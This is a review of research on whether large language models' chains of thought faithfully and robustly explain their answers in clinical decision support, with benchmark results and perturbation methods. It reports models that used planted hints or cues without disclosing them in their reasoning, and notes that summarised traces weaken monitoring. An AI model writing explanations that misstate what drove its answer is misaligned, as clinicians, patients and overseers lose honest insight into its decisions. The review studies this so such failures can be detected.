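# Chain-of-thought robustness in large language models used for clinical decision support

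## Reasoning traces and their use in clinical decision support

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the text before it. A chain of thought is text in which a model sets out intermediate steps towards an answer. Clinical decision support is software that helps with diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe wide interest in using language models at every stage of care, including symptom assessment before a visit, diagnosis, treatment planning and follow-up.

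When a large language model suggests a diagnosis, it usually gives reasons too. Those reasons sometimes describe how the model reached the diagnosis, and readers tend to assume that they do. But the same process generates both the reasons and the diagnosis, and nothing in it guarantees that the reasons explain the diagnosis.

### Where the written steps come from

Prompting was the first way to get reasoning traces from a model. A user adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out steps before it answers. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) note that this splits a problem into smaller pieces, some of which can still be wrong.

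The steps can help because everything the model has written becomes part of its input. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. Once the model has written "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072", it can take the final answer, 7.2%, from that line. But the question is also still in the input, so the model may answer directly from it without using the steps, and the finished text would look the same.

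The newer way to get reasoning traces is to train a model to write a long one before it replies. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and OpenAI's o1 series, from 2024, was an early example. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, many of them written by a stronger model. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a reward function scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

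Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, survey the rewards developers use to train medical models. The simplest reward gives credit only for a correct final answer, while more elaborate ones also grade safety and the coherence of the reasoning. One model in the survey, AlphaMed, learned to reason step by step through medical problems from rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions, without example reasoning chains. Rewarding the correct answer favours any text that makes that answer more likely, whether or not the text describes what the model computed.

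### The trace and the response

A reasoning model produces a trace and then a response, which is the reply the user sees. The response often includes its own explanation, which can leave out things in the trace.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally withhold the full reasoning traces of their frontier models and show users at most a summary. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot hide the traces, and much of the research on traces therefore uses these models.

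Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort what an observer might see into four tiers, starting with the one closest to the computation:

- the model's internal activations
- the raw trace
- a processed trace, such as a provider's summary
- the explanation in the interface or report

Each step down the list can lose information. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues argue this but did not measure it, because their experiments cover only the first two tiers. The loss matters for catching errors with a monitor, a second model that reads a trace or response and flags suspect answers. Even a trace published in full could still misdescribe the computation behind it.

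### Who reads the explanation

Some of these tools are for clinicians, including one from the US company OpenEvidence that helps doctors search the medical literature. On 3 December 2026, the company announced that any US hospital or health system could build the tool into its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A doctor who reads an explanation there has usually met the patient, can open the chart, and knows enough to notice when the explanation mentions a finding that isn't in the chart.

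Patients also use such systems directly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) announced the launch of a service that lets US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. A patient may be able to judge the response only by how it reads. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that patients' informal use of general chatbots is the most widespread medical use of language models.

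### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

One exam question in Afolabi and colleagues' study is about a six-month-old boy who has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. He has light skin and silver hair, and his neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, contain large vacuoles with microbes inside. The answer is option A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder.

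Suppose the prompt also contains the line "Hint: The correct answer is option A." The model picks A, which is correct, and explains that the hair, the skin and the vacuoles point to Chediak-Higashi. A specialist would accept every word of the explanation. But if the same model picks option B, a different immune deficiency, without the hint, then the hint produced the answer and the explanation left it out.

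Plausibility is how convincing the stated reasoning is to a reader, and faithfulness is how closely it reflects what produced the answer. The explanation of the boy's illness is highly plausible but not very faithful.

Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on 100 questions. Without hints, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92%, 86% and 89% right. With a hint naming the correct option, all three scored 99% or 100%. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's sometimes did. The models would have answered most of the questions correctly anyway, so the hint may not have affected those answers. The most informative cases are the ten or so per model where the hint seems to have changed a wrong answer to a right one.

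An expert's approval of a reasoning trace cannot show whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people who judge an explanation can only measure its plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Evidence that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't settle the question either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

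A robust model keeps the right answer and sound reasoning when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and revises them when the changes do matter. Researchers test robustness with perturbations (controlled edits to the question or the reasoning) and count answer flips (changes in the final answer after an edit). In the boy's case, a slightly different blood pressure should change nothing. If an edit replaced the hair, skin and blood findings with delayed umbilical cord separation and infections without pus, the better answer would be leukocyte adhesion deficiency, and a model that stayed with Chediak-Higashi would fail. Robustness does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model could pass every such test and still write explanations that have little to do with its answers. A perfectly faithful trace, in turn, might reveal that an answer rested on a bad reason.

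### Decorative chains

A chain of thought can accurately describe why a model chose its answer without having affected that answer. For example, if a model selects Chediak-Higashi syndrome because of the patient's silver hair before it writes any reasoning, and then writes a paragraph about the silver hair, deleting the paragraph would not change the diagnosis. The paragraph would still fairly describe why the model chose that diagnosis.

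Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, call a chain of thought decorative when it does not causally drive the final answer. They treat this as a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which also requires the chain to misdescribe what did drive the answer. A decorative chain may still be useful because a reader can check its facts, but the reader cannot assume that an error in the chain led to an error in the answer, or that a sound chain led to a sound answer. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed may still be faithful, but there are more ways for it to be unfaithful.

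### How the tests arose

In 2020 researchers had no agreed way to test for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing work relied on a few unstated assumptions. One was that a model decides similar cases in similar ways only if its reasoning is similar. They also criticized most papers for looking for a single counter-example to show that an explanation method was unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a counter-example will always turn up, and they asked instead for a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough to use.

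In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They added a cue to the prompt that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was the same letter. In another, the prompt included somebody's suggested answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

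Two quantities come out of a test like this. Uptake is how often the model chooses the answer that the cue endorses. Disclosure is whether the trace or the response mentions the cue. The usual score looks only at cases in which the cue changed the answer:

disclosure rate = (answers switched to the cued option, with the cue mentioned) ÷ (all answers switched to the cued option)

Lanham and colleagues took another approach in the same year and interfered with the chain itself. Their subject was a 175-billion-parameter assistant model at Anthropic, and they used eight multiple-choice tasks. They did four things to its chains:

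- cut the chain short and asked for the answer at once
- inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there
- reworded the chain, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information
- replaced the chain with rows of dots, in case the extra computing time was what helped

Rewording made little difference, and the dots did not help. Results from the first two tests varied widely by task. The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions.

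To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often a shortened chain gave the same answer as the full one, and measured the area above the curve. A value of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer. Algebra scored 0.44, MMLU (examination questions across 57 subjects) scored 0.12, and the easiest science set scored 0.02. One explanation they offer is that the model relied on the chain for tasks it did poorly without one. Its accuracy on algebra rose from 28% to 43% with a chain, while its accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without one. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

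Reasoning models raised again the question of whether a trace shows what influenced the answer, since their developers had trained them to work through problems in the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of cue to general-knowledge and graduate science questions. According to Young, when a cue changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer.

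Those rates did not hold for reasoning models in general. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found disclosure rates from 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of responses, which are the only part of the output a patient sees. The figures depend on how one decides that a text has mentioned a cue. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

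*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A chain that leaves out one influence is incomplete, but the influences it does report may be real.

Researchers have also continued to study whether answers depend on the written steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates that about 35% of the steps in traces from Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, have almost no effect on the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason relied on their steps more. Removing a step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54% of the time on school mathematics problems.

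### The medical question sets

Most medical versions of these tests draw on three public collections:

- MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Most describe a patient and offer several options, as in the case of the boy with silver hair.
- MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance examinations. Its questions are often short and factual, such as which drug prevents acute mountain sickness.
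- PubMedQA asks about the findings of biomedical research, and the answer is yes, no or maybe.

Multiple choice is the most common format because it makes perturbation tests easy to run and precise to score. A script can read the chosen letter and detect when it changes, and a cue can name a specific option. This allowed Xu and colleagues to run about 364,000 generations. Free-text answers need a judge, and Ren and colleagues warn that scores then vary with the judge.

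Xu and colleagues point out that a fixed list of options limits what a chain can usefully contribute. They add that the wrong options seldom include a dangerous condition when the right answer is a mild one, so their tests rarely detected a switch from a dangerous condition to a harmless one, the kind of answer flip they consider most hazardous. Ren and colleagues note that examination questions often lack context that a clinician would need. The questions may also have been in the models' training data, because the collections are public.

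MedQA scores are now of little use for evaluating the best systems. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first system to answer every question correctly, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Ren and colleagues built a harder set, MR-Bench, from real hospital data, and found that even advanced models did markedly worse on it than on examinations.

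## How step-by-step reasoning changes clinical accuracy

Step-by-step prompting became known for its results on mathematics and logic problems. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also helps with clinical text, which is often fragmented, ungrammatical and full of abbreviations. They ran 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks come from *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark whose reference answers come from the original datasets, and include classifying diseases, extracting information from notes, answering questions and summarizing.

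Each model did every task under two prompts. One asked for the final answer and nothing else. The other asked the model to work step by step and then answer. Only the final answer counted towards the score, and the effect of reasoning is the difference:

ΔScore = score with chain of thought − score with direct answer

The score is accuracy for classification, F1 (which penalizes both missed and spurious items) for extraction, and word overlap with a reference text for question answering and summaries. A model's overall score is its average over the 87 tasks.

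Wu and colleagues found that 82 of 95 models did worse with a step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o fell 3.5 points, from 44.2 to 40.7, and DeepSeek-R1 fell 2.1 points, from 44.2 to 42.1. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The wording of the prompts does not seem to explain the declines, because four models still lost 1.2 to 3.4 points when the researchers tried other phrasings.

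Weaker models lost more on average, with the bottom fifth losing 9.9% of their score and the top fifth losing 5.8%. But individual models varied a lot. Qwen3-32B, in the top fifth, lost 16% in its thinking mode, while some of the smallest Qwen3 models gained. The effect also varied by model in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, where a chain of thought lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical questions by 12.1 points but changed Qwen2.5-14B's by no more than one point.

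Some of the loss may come from answers that the scoring script could not read. For one of their later analyses, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with a chain of thought, so some models evidently did not. The same problem affects *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which found that step-by-step prompting lowered the accuracy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, from 47.6% to 41.9% on MedMCQA. The prompting changed 750 answers from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right. But the study limited output to 256 tokens and marked unreadable answers as wrong, so a chain that was cut off before naming an option counted as an error.

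Some of MedGemma's errors were real. In one case, it identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then continued its reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

### Why the chains might have hurt

Wu and colleagues looked for explanations in the chains themselves, starting with length. For four models, they sorted the chains on each task by word count and split them into ten equal groups. Within each group they compared the two prompts on the same cases:

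relative change = (score with chain of thought − direct score) ÷ direct score

The loss of accuracy was larger for longer reasoning chains. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5% among the shortest chains to 15% among the longest, and for Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, it rose from about 5% to 22%.

Hard problems lead models to write longer chains, so it matters that both prompts were tested on the same cases. *Concise-9B* (2026) shows this outside medicine. Longer traces are less often correct, yet raising the limit on trace length improves accuracy because long traces can finish. Wu and colleagues' pairing removes much of this problem but not all, because the cases with the longest chains could also be the ones where writing out steps helps least, whatever the length. Expressing the loss as a percentage of the direct score also exaggerates the trend, since direct scores were somewhat lower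 on cases with long chains. A 3-point loss is 6% of a score of 50 but 10% of a score of 30. Showing that length causes errors would require varying the length while keeping the case the same.

They also asked whether the chain stayed close to the patient's record. Software extracted the medical concepts in the input, C(input), and in the chain, C(chain), and they computed two measures:

overlap = concepts in both ÷ concepts in either = |C(chain) ∩ C(input)| ÷ |C(chain) ∪ C(input)|

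coverage = concepts in both ÷ concepts in the input = |C(chain) ∩ C(input)| ÷ |C(input)|

Reasoning lowered accuracy by less as either measure rose. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning is more reliable when it stays grounded in the record.

Overlap is a questionable measure of grounding because it still partly measures length. Suppose a note contains ten concepts. One chain mentions eight of them and adds eight others, perhaps because it considers alternative diagnoses. Its coverage is 0.8 and its overlap is 8/18, or 0.44. A terse chain that mentions five of the ten and nothing else scores 0.5 on both measures, so it has the higher overlap even though it omits half the note's concepts.

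Coverage is the better evidence because it doesn't penalize longer chains. But direct answers also scored higher on the cases where coverage was high, and grounding can't explain that because direct answers have no chain. High coverage must therefore partly reflect easier cases, such as short notes with few concepts to mention.

Chains that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count and "pft" for pulmonary function test, while chains that led to right answers contained more names of diseases and treatments. Wu and colleagues excluded words that were already in the input, so copying does not fully explain the difference. But they pooled the word counts across cases, so the pattern could have appeared simply because tasks about laboratory values were harder.

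Finally, they used OpenAI's o3 to look for three kinds of error in chains from three hospital-record tasks, one on predicting death and two on diagnosis. A hallucination is a claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports. An omission leaves out an important fact from the record. An incomplete chain breaks off or does not justify its answer. The table gives the percentage of chains with each error.

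| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incompleteness | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert reviewed 200 of the judgements and agreed with o3 on at least 97% of the errors it had flagged. That figure doesn't account for errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed chains that treated a patient's past condition as current. Hallucination was the main problem for every model except Me-LLaMA, whose developers trained it mostly on medical questions and answers rather than records. These rates describe the chains, and a model that answers directly may misread the record just as often without leaving any reasoning to inspect.

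### Asking for reasoning and switching it on

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes a reasoning trace even when the prompt asks for only an answer. Its 2.1-point loss therefore comes from being asked to explain itself again in the response rather than from reasoning itself.

The Qwen3 models make it possible to separate the two, because users can turn their built-in reasoning on or off. Wu and colleagues' full results include eight sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. Here are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter version:

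| Qwen3-8B | Direct-answer prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning off | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| Built-in reasoning on | 40.0 | 37.1 |

Turning reasoning on raised the direct-answer score by 6.1 points, while the step-by-step prompt lowered the score whether reasoning was on or off. All eight model sizes scored higher on direct answers with reasoning on, by about 2 to 6 points. The study's main result is therefore about a style of prompting, and its data suggest that trained reasoning helps with clinical text.

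Telling a model not to reason is also a weak control. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep reasoning despite this instruction, so a "direct" answer may still follow some reasoning.

### A checklist for radiology reports

Generic instructions such as "solve it step by step" let the model choose the steps. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a prompt that specifies six checks of a radiology report: anatomy, measurements, consistency between sections, agreement between the detailed findings and the concluding impression, completeness, and terminology.

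They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, on 1,200 reports from a Beijing hospital. Staff had already found 1,170 errors in 900 of the reports, and the other 300 had none. To get credit, a model had to locate an error to within a sentence and assign it to the right category. The score was

F1 = 2 × errors found ÷ (2 × errors found + false alarms + errors missed)

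Models averaged an F1 of 0.77 when simply asked to list errors and 0.85 with the checklist, and every model improved. The gains were largest for wrong interpretations (0.57 to 0.75) and for missing or unsupported findings (0.64 to 0.82). F1 for numerical errors started higher and rose less, from 0.84 to 0.89.

A generic step-by-step prompt helped here too, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.88 with the plain request to 0.90. The checklist raised it further, to 0.93, but it also told the model what to look for. None of the prompts asked for a bare answer while listing the six checks, so the results don't show whether the further gain came from better instructions or better reasoning.

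Three quarters of the test reports contained an error, far more than in practice. The team estimated how the system would perform if 2% of reports contained errors, assuming a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 91%. Out of 1,000 reports, the system would flag about 103. Only 15 of those would contain an error, and the system would miss another five reports with errors.

### When longer reasoning pays

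Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, changed the length of reasoning directly. They used Google's Gemma-3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters and MedGemma, its medically trained version, with 4 and 27 billion. If a model's chain was shorter than a set minimum, their software sent it back with an instruction to keep reflecting, and repeated this until the chain was long enough.

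They ran this on MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 medical questions, and on 1,000 questions from PubMedQA. For PubMedQA they tested the models both with and without the research abstract that contains the answer. MedGemma 27B's accuracy (%) was as follows:

| Questions | Direct | Ordinary chain of thought | At least 128 tokens | At least 512 tokens | At least 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
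| MIRAGE, no abstract | 59.9 | 61.7 | 58.1 | 75.1 | 80.1 |
| PubMedQA, no abstract | 43.3 | 35.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| PubMedQA, with abstract | 74.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

More reasoning improved the model's accuracy when it had to answer from memory but reduced it when the model had the abstract. The two PubMedQA rows use the same model and questions, so the abstract probably explains the difference. With the abstract, all five models scored 7 to 13 points below their best setting when pushed to 1,024 tokens. That range is probably a little high, because each model's best setting was picked after the results were seen.

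Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting also made small models less accurate. Gemma-3 1B's accuracy on MIRAGE fell from 34.6% to 27.7%, although forcing the model to reason for 1,024 tokens raised it to 46.2%.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call the loss overthinking and suggest that models second-guess correct answers they have taken from the abstract. As evidence, they report that 13.2% of initially correct answers became wrong during extended reasoning for MedGemma 4B on PubMedQA with the abstract, compared with 1.8% for MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE without it. Because the model, the questions and the context all differ, the comparison can't show that the abstract caused the second-guessing. The method may also contribute, since repeatedly telling a model to keep reflecting could itself suggest that its first answer was wrong.

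Other researchers use "overthinking" more loosely. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines it as extra thought tokens that don't improve performance, so it is wasteful but not necessarily harmful. By that definition, overthinking is common in medical models. *MedPsy* (2026) limited a 4-billion-parameter medical model's thinking to 300 tokens, and the model kept 96.6% of the score it got without the limit across seven sets of closed-ended questions.

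*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how much accuracy six models lost by continuing to reason on general benchmarks. It sampled answers at regular points along each reasoning trace and compared accuracy at the end with accuracy at the best point. The average loss ranged from 5.6 to 13.4 points across models. The best point can be identified only afterwards, and some of the apparent loss will be due to chance.

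A long trace can also fail by running on without giving an answer. The clinical model in *MamaReason* (2026) gave no acceptable answer at the first attempt in 94 of 434 cases, mostly because it was still reasoning near the token limit. By then it had often reached a diagnosis and was repeating it. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens produced only eight more answers. In a study that sorts traces by length, such failures would make long reasoning look inaccurate, even though the problem is that the model doesn't stop.

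### Effort settings in newer models

Many systems now let users choose how much a model reasons. Several studies have compared these settings on medical tasks, but not yet with current frontier models.

In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked each of 193 questions from a British postgraduate examination three times per mode. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* varied the effort setting of GPT-5, as did *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which used 50 radiology cases. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* had models choose which specialist a patient should see first.

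| Task | Model | Accuracy with less reasoning | Accuracy with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine examination | GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Ophthalmology questions | GPT-5 | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Ophthalmology questions | GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Radiology cases | GPT-5 | 25% | 26% |
| Choice of specialist | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| Choice of specialist | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 43.8% |

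On the examinations, the stronger models had little room to improve. When Diyasena and colleagues took the majority of three attempts, GPT-5.2's two modes differed on only seven questions. The thinking mode was right on six of them, but seven questions are too few to rule out chance. In radiology there was plenty of room to improve, but high effort gained only one point and increased the time per case from 10 seconds to 66. The Qwen3 results should be read with more caution, because the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were trained separately and may differ in other ways. In emergency triage, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* also found little or no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did about as well as the others.

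The clearest case of reasoning harming a recent model's performance is in note-writing. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, gave three models 326 conversations between patients and clinicians and asked for a structured visit note, with built-in reasoning on or off. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's average similarity to the reference notes from 0.515 to 0.454, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B each fell by less than 0.01. Faisal also used GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B to rate the notes on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4's scores fell by 0.8 and 1.1 points, respectively, with reasoning on. No clinician rated the notes, and both methods compared them with a reference, so good notes may have scored lower because they were written differently.

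Extra reasoning may have hurt both note-writing and PubMedQA with the abstract because the model was already given everything it needed. This can't be a general rule, because the Qwen3 models in Wu and colleagues' study were also given the clinical text and did better with reasoning on. A better average also doesn't mean that every case improves. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, outside medicine, models often solve more tasks overall at higher effort but fail some that they solve at lower effort.

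Reasoning can also affect whether and when a model commits to an answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen models with thinking on were slightly more accurate on medical questions and slightly less likely to decline to answer. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), seven models with thinking on gave a diagnosis too early in 94% to 99.7% of cases when evidence about a patient arrived in stages.

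## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

To test whether a particular answer depends on the written steps, researchers damage the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did on general questions in 2023. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain of thought shows only whether writing steps helps on average.

In August 2026 Xu and colleagues did the same for medicine. They tested 14 models: nine ordinary open-weight models and two reasoning models, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU.

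### Editing the chain

Their software makes seven kinds of edit, in 17 variants:

| Edit | Variants | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | 3 | Keeps the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps |
| Delete | 3 | Removes one step at random |
| Substitute | 3 | Picks a number in the chain and shifts it by −3, −1, +1, +2 or +7 |
| Insert | 2 | Adds an irrelevant remark, such as a note about the order of operations |
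| Reorder | 2 | Swaps two neighbouring steps |
| Paraphrase | 2 | Replaces words with synonyms, such as "therefore" with "hence" |
| Swap operands | 2 | Turns "X and Y" into "Y and X" |

The model first answers the question normally. The software removes the final answer from the chain of thought, makes one edit, and gives the model the question and the edited chain. The model then continues the chain until it reaches an answer. The researchers leave out cases where an edit is impossible, such as deleting a step from a one-step chain.

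Most of these edits barely change the medical content. Substitution can make a clinical claim false by changing an age, a dose or a laboratory value, but it could instead change the "2" in "Step 2", because the published rule doesn't exclude step labels. The inserted remarks are mostly about mathematics. If a chain includes the fact that acetazolamide prevents mountain sickness, only truncation or deletion can remove it.

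### Accuracy stayed level, but answers changed

For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged the effect of five edits (truncation to 50%, deletion, substitution, insertion and reordering):

ΔAcc = accuracy with the original chain − accuracy with the edited chain

When the chain was damaged, the median change in score across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 of them moved by no more than 1.6 points. GPT-4o lost 0.3 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.6. Seven models did slightly better, but only Mistral-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1 improved by more than chance would explain.

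Two medical models lost more accuracy. Meditron-7B fell by 3.2 points and OpenBioLLM-8B by 4.1. Xu and colleagues call them short-chain anomalies and suggest that edits mattered because the chains were so short. That explanation is doubtful because BioMistral-7B also wrote very short chains, and its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Meditron's accuracy was 24% before any edit, roughly what guessing would give.

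Step-by-step prompting changed the scores of the nine ordinary open-weight models by a median of −0.4 points compared with direct answers, so at most four of the nine did better with it. The scores of Gemma-2-9B and Med42-8B changed by a point or less, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7 points and Meditron lost 15.4.

Level accuracy does not mean that the answers stayed the same. An edit can turn a right answer wrong, turn a wrong answer right, or move the model from one wrong option to another, and accuracy shows only the balance. Here is how often four of the edits changed the answer in the five general-purpose models, next to each model's overall change in accuracy:

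| Model | Truncate | Delete | Insert | Paraphrase | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 22% | 15% | 23% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 16% | 18% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 15% | 3% | 9% | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 6% | 3% | 3% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0% | −1.2 |

Mistral and Llama changed their answers about as often after a harmless paraphrase as after losing a step. Their answers seem to be sensitive to any change in the text, regardless of its meaning. Truncation changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, while an irrelevant remark changed only 1%, so some of its answers probably depended on the missing steps. Its accuracy hardly fell because the new answers were right nearly as often as the old ones. The chain therefore seems to have influenced the model's choices without making them much better.

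### Early commitment

A model commits early if it has settled on an answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. Xu and colleagues measure this with the Early-Commitment Rate (ECR):

ECR = questions where at least one truncated chain led to the original answer ÷ all questions

The ECR was 0.92 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.93 for both reasoning models. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM scored 0, but only because their chains were too short to truncate.

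In one experiment, instructing GPT-4o-mini to rely on its reasoning made almost no difference to the ECR, which went from 0.938 to 0.927. The prompt required the final letter to follow from the written steps, and the model was to revise the steps if the letter did not.

The ECR probably overstates early commitment because it counts a question if any one of the three truncations preserves the answer. One of these truncations keeps 75% of the chain, which may already name the right option. Llama-3.1-8B has an ECR of 0.87 even though truncation changed its answer 26% of the time.

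A bigger problem is that the model keeps writing after the cut, so it can replace the lost steps and then use the replacements. The open-weight models also picked the most likely next token every time, which made them likely to write much the same steps again. A model that needed every step could therefore still score well on this measure.

Lanham and colleagues avoided this by asking for the answer immediately after the cut. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adapts their method to reasoning models. After each step, the researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning trace, followed by the opening words of an answer, so the model has to answer at once. Repeating this along the trace gives a series of answers:

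T = (A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

If a model gives the same diagnosis with no reasoning and after every step of the trace, it didn't need the trace to reach that diagnosis. If the diagnosis changes after the fourth step and then stays the same, that step is a good place to look for the reason.

### Hiding the evidence in the question

In another test, which they call causal ablation, Afolabi and colleagues gave the three models from their hint test the same 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. For one step at a time, the researchers then replaced the quoted text in the question with "[REDACTED]" and asked the model again.

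This test removes evidence from the question, although it is described as removing a reasoning step. The model then answers again without seeing its earlier reasoning, so the step it originally wrote plays no part in the second attempt. The test can therefore show whether the answer depends on the evidence that a step cited, but not whether the answer depended on writing the step.

In the case of the boy with silver hair, the first step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections" from the question. With those words hidden, the question still gave "his bacterial infections" as the reason he had been in hospital and included descriptions of his hair and the vacuoles in his neutrophils. A good doctor would make the same diagnosis from the remaining details.

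The study uses four measures:

- Causal Density is the share of steps whose redaction changed the answer, averaged over all questions.
- Damage is the share of redactions that left the model with a wrong answer, averaged over the questions it first got right.
- Rescue is the share of redactions that gave the model the right answer, averaged over the questions it first got wrong.
- Causal Net Flip = Damage − Rescue.

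| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy after redaction | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Causal Density | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Damage | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rescue | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Causal Net Flip | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

(The published net flips differ slightly from Damage minus Rescue. The paper's main text also puts Claude's fall in accuracy at 0.01, but its Damage and Rescue rates fit the 0.08 in the table.)

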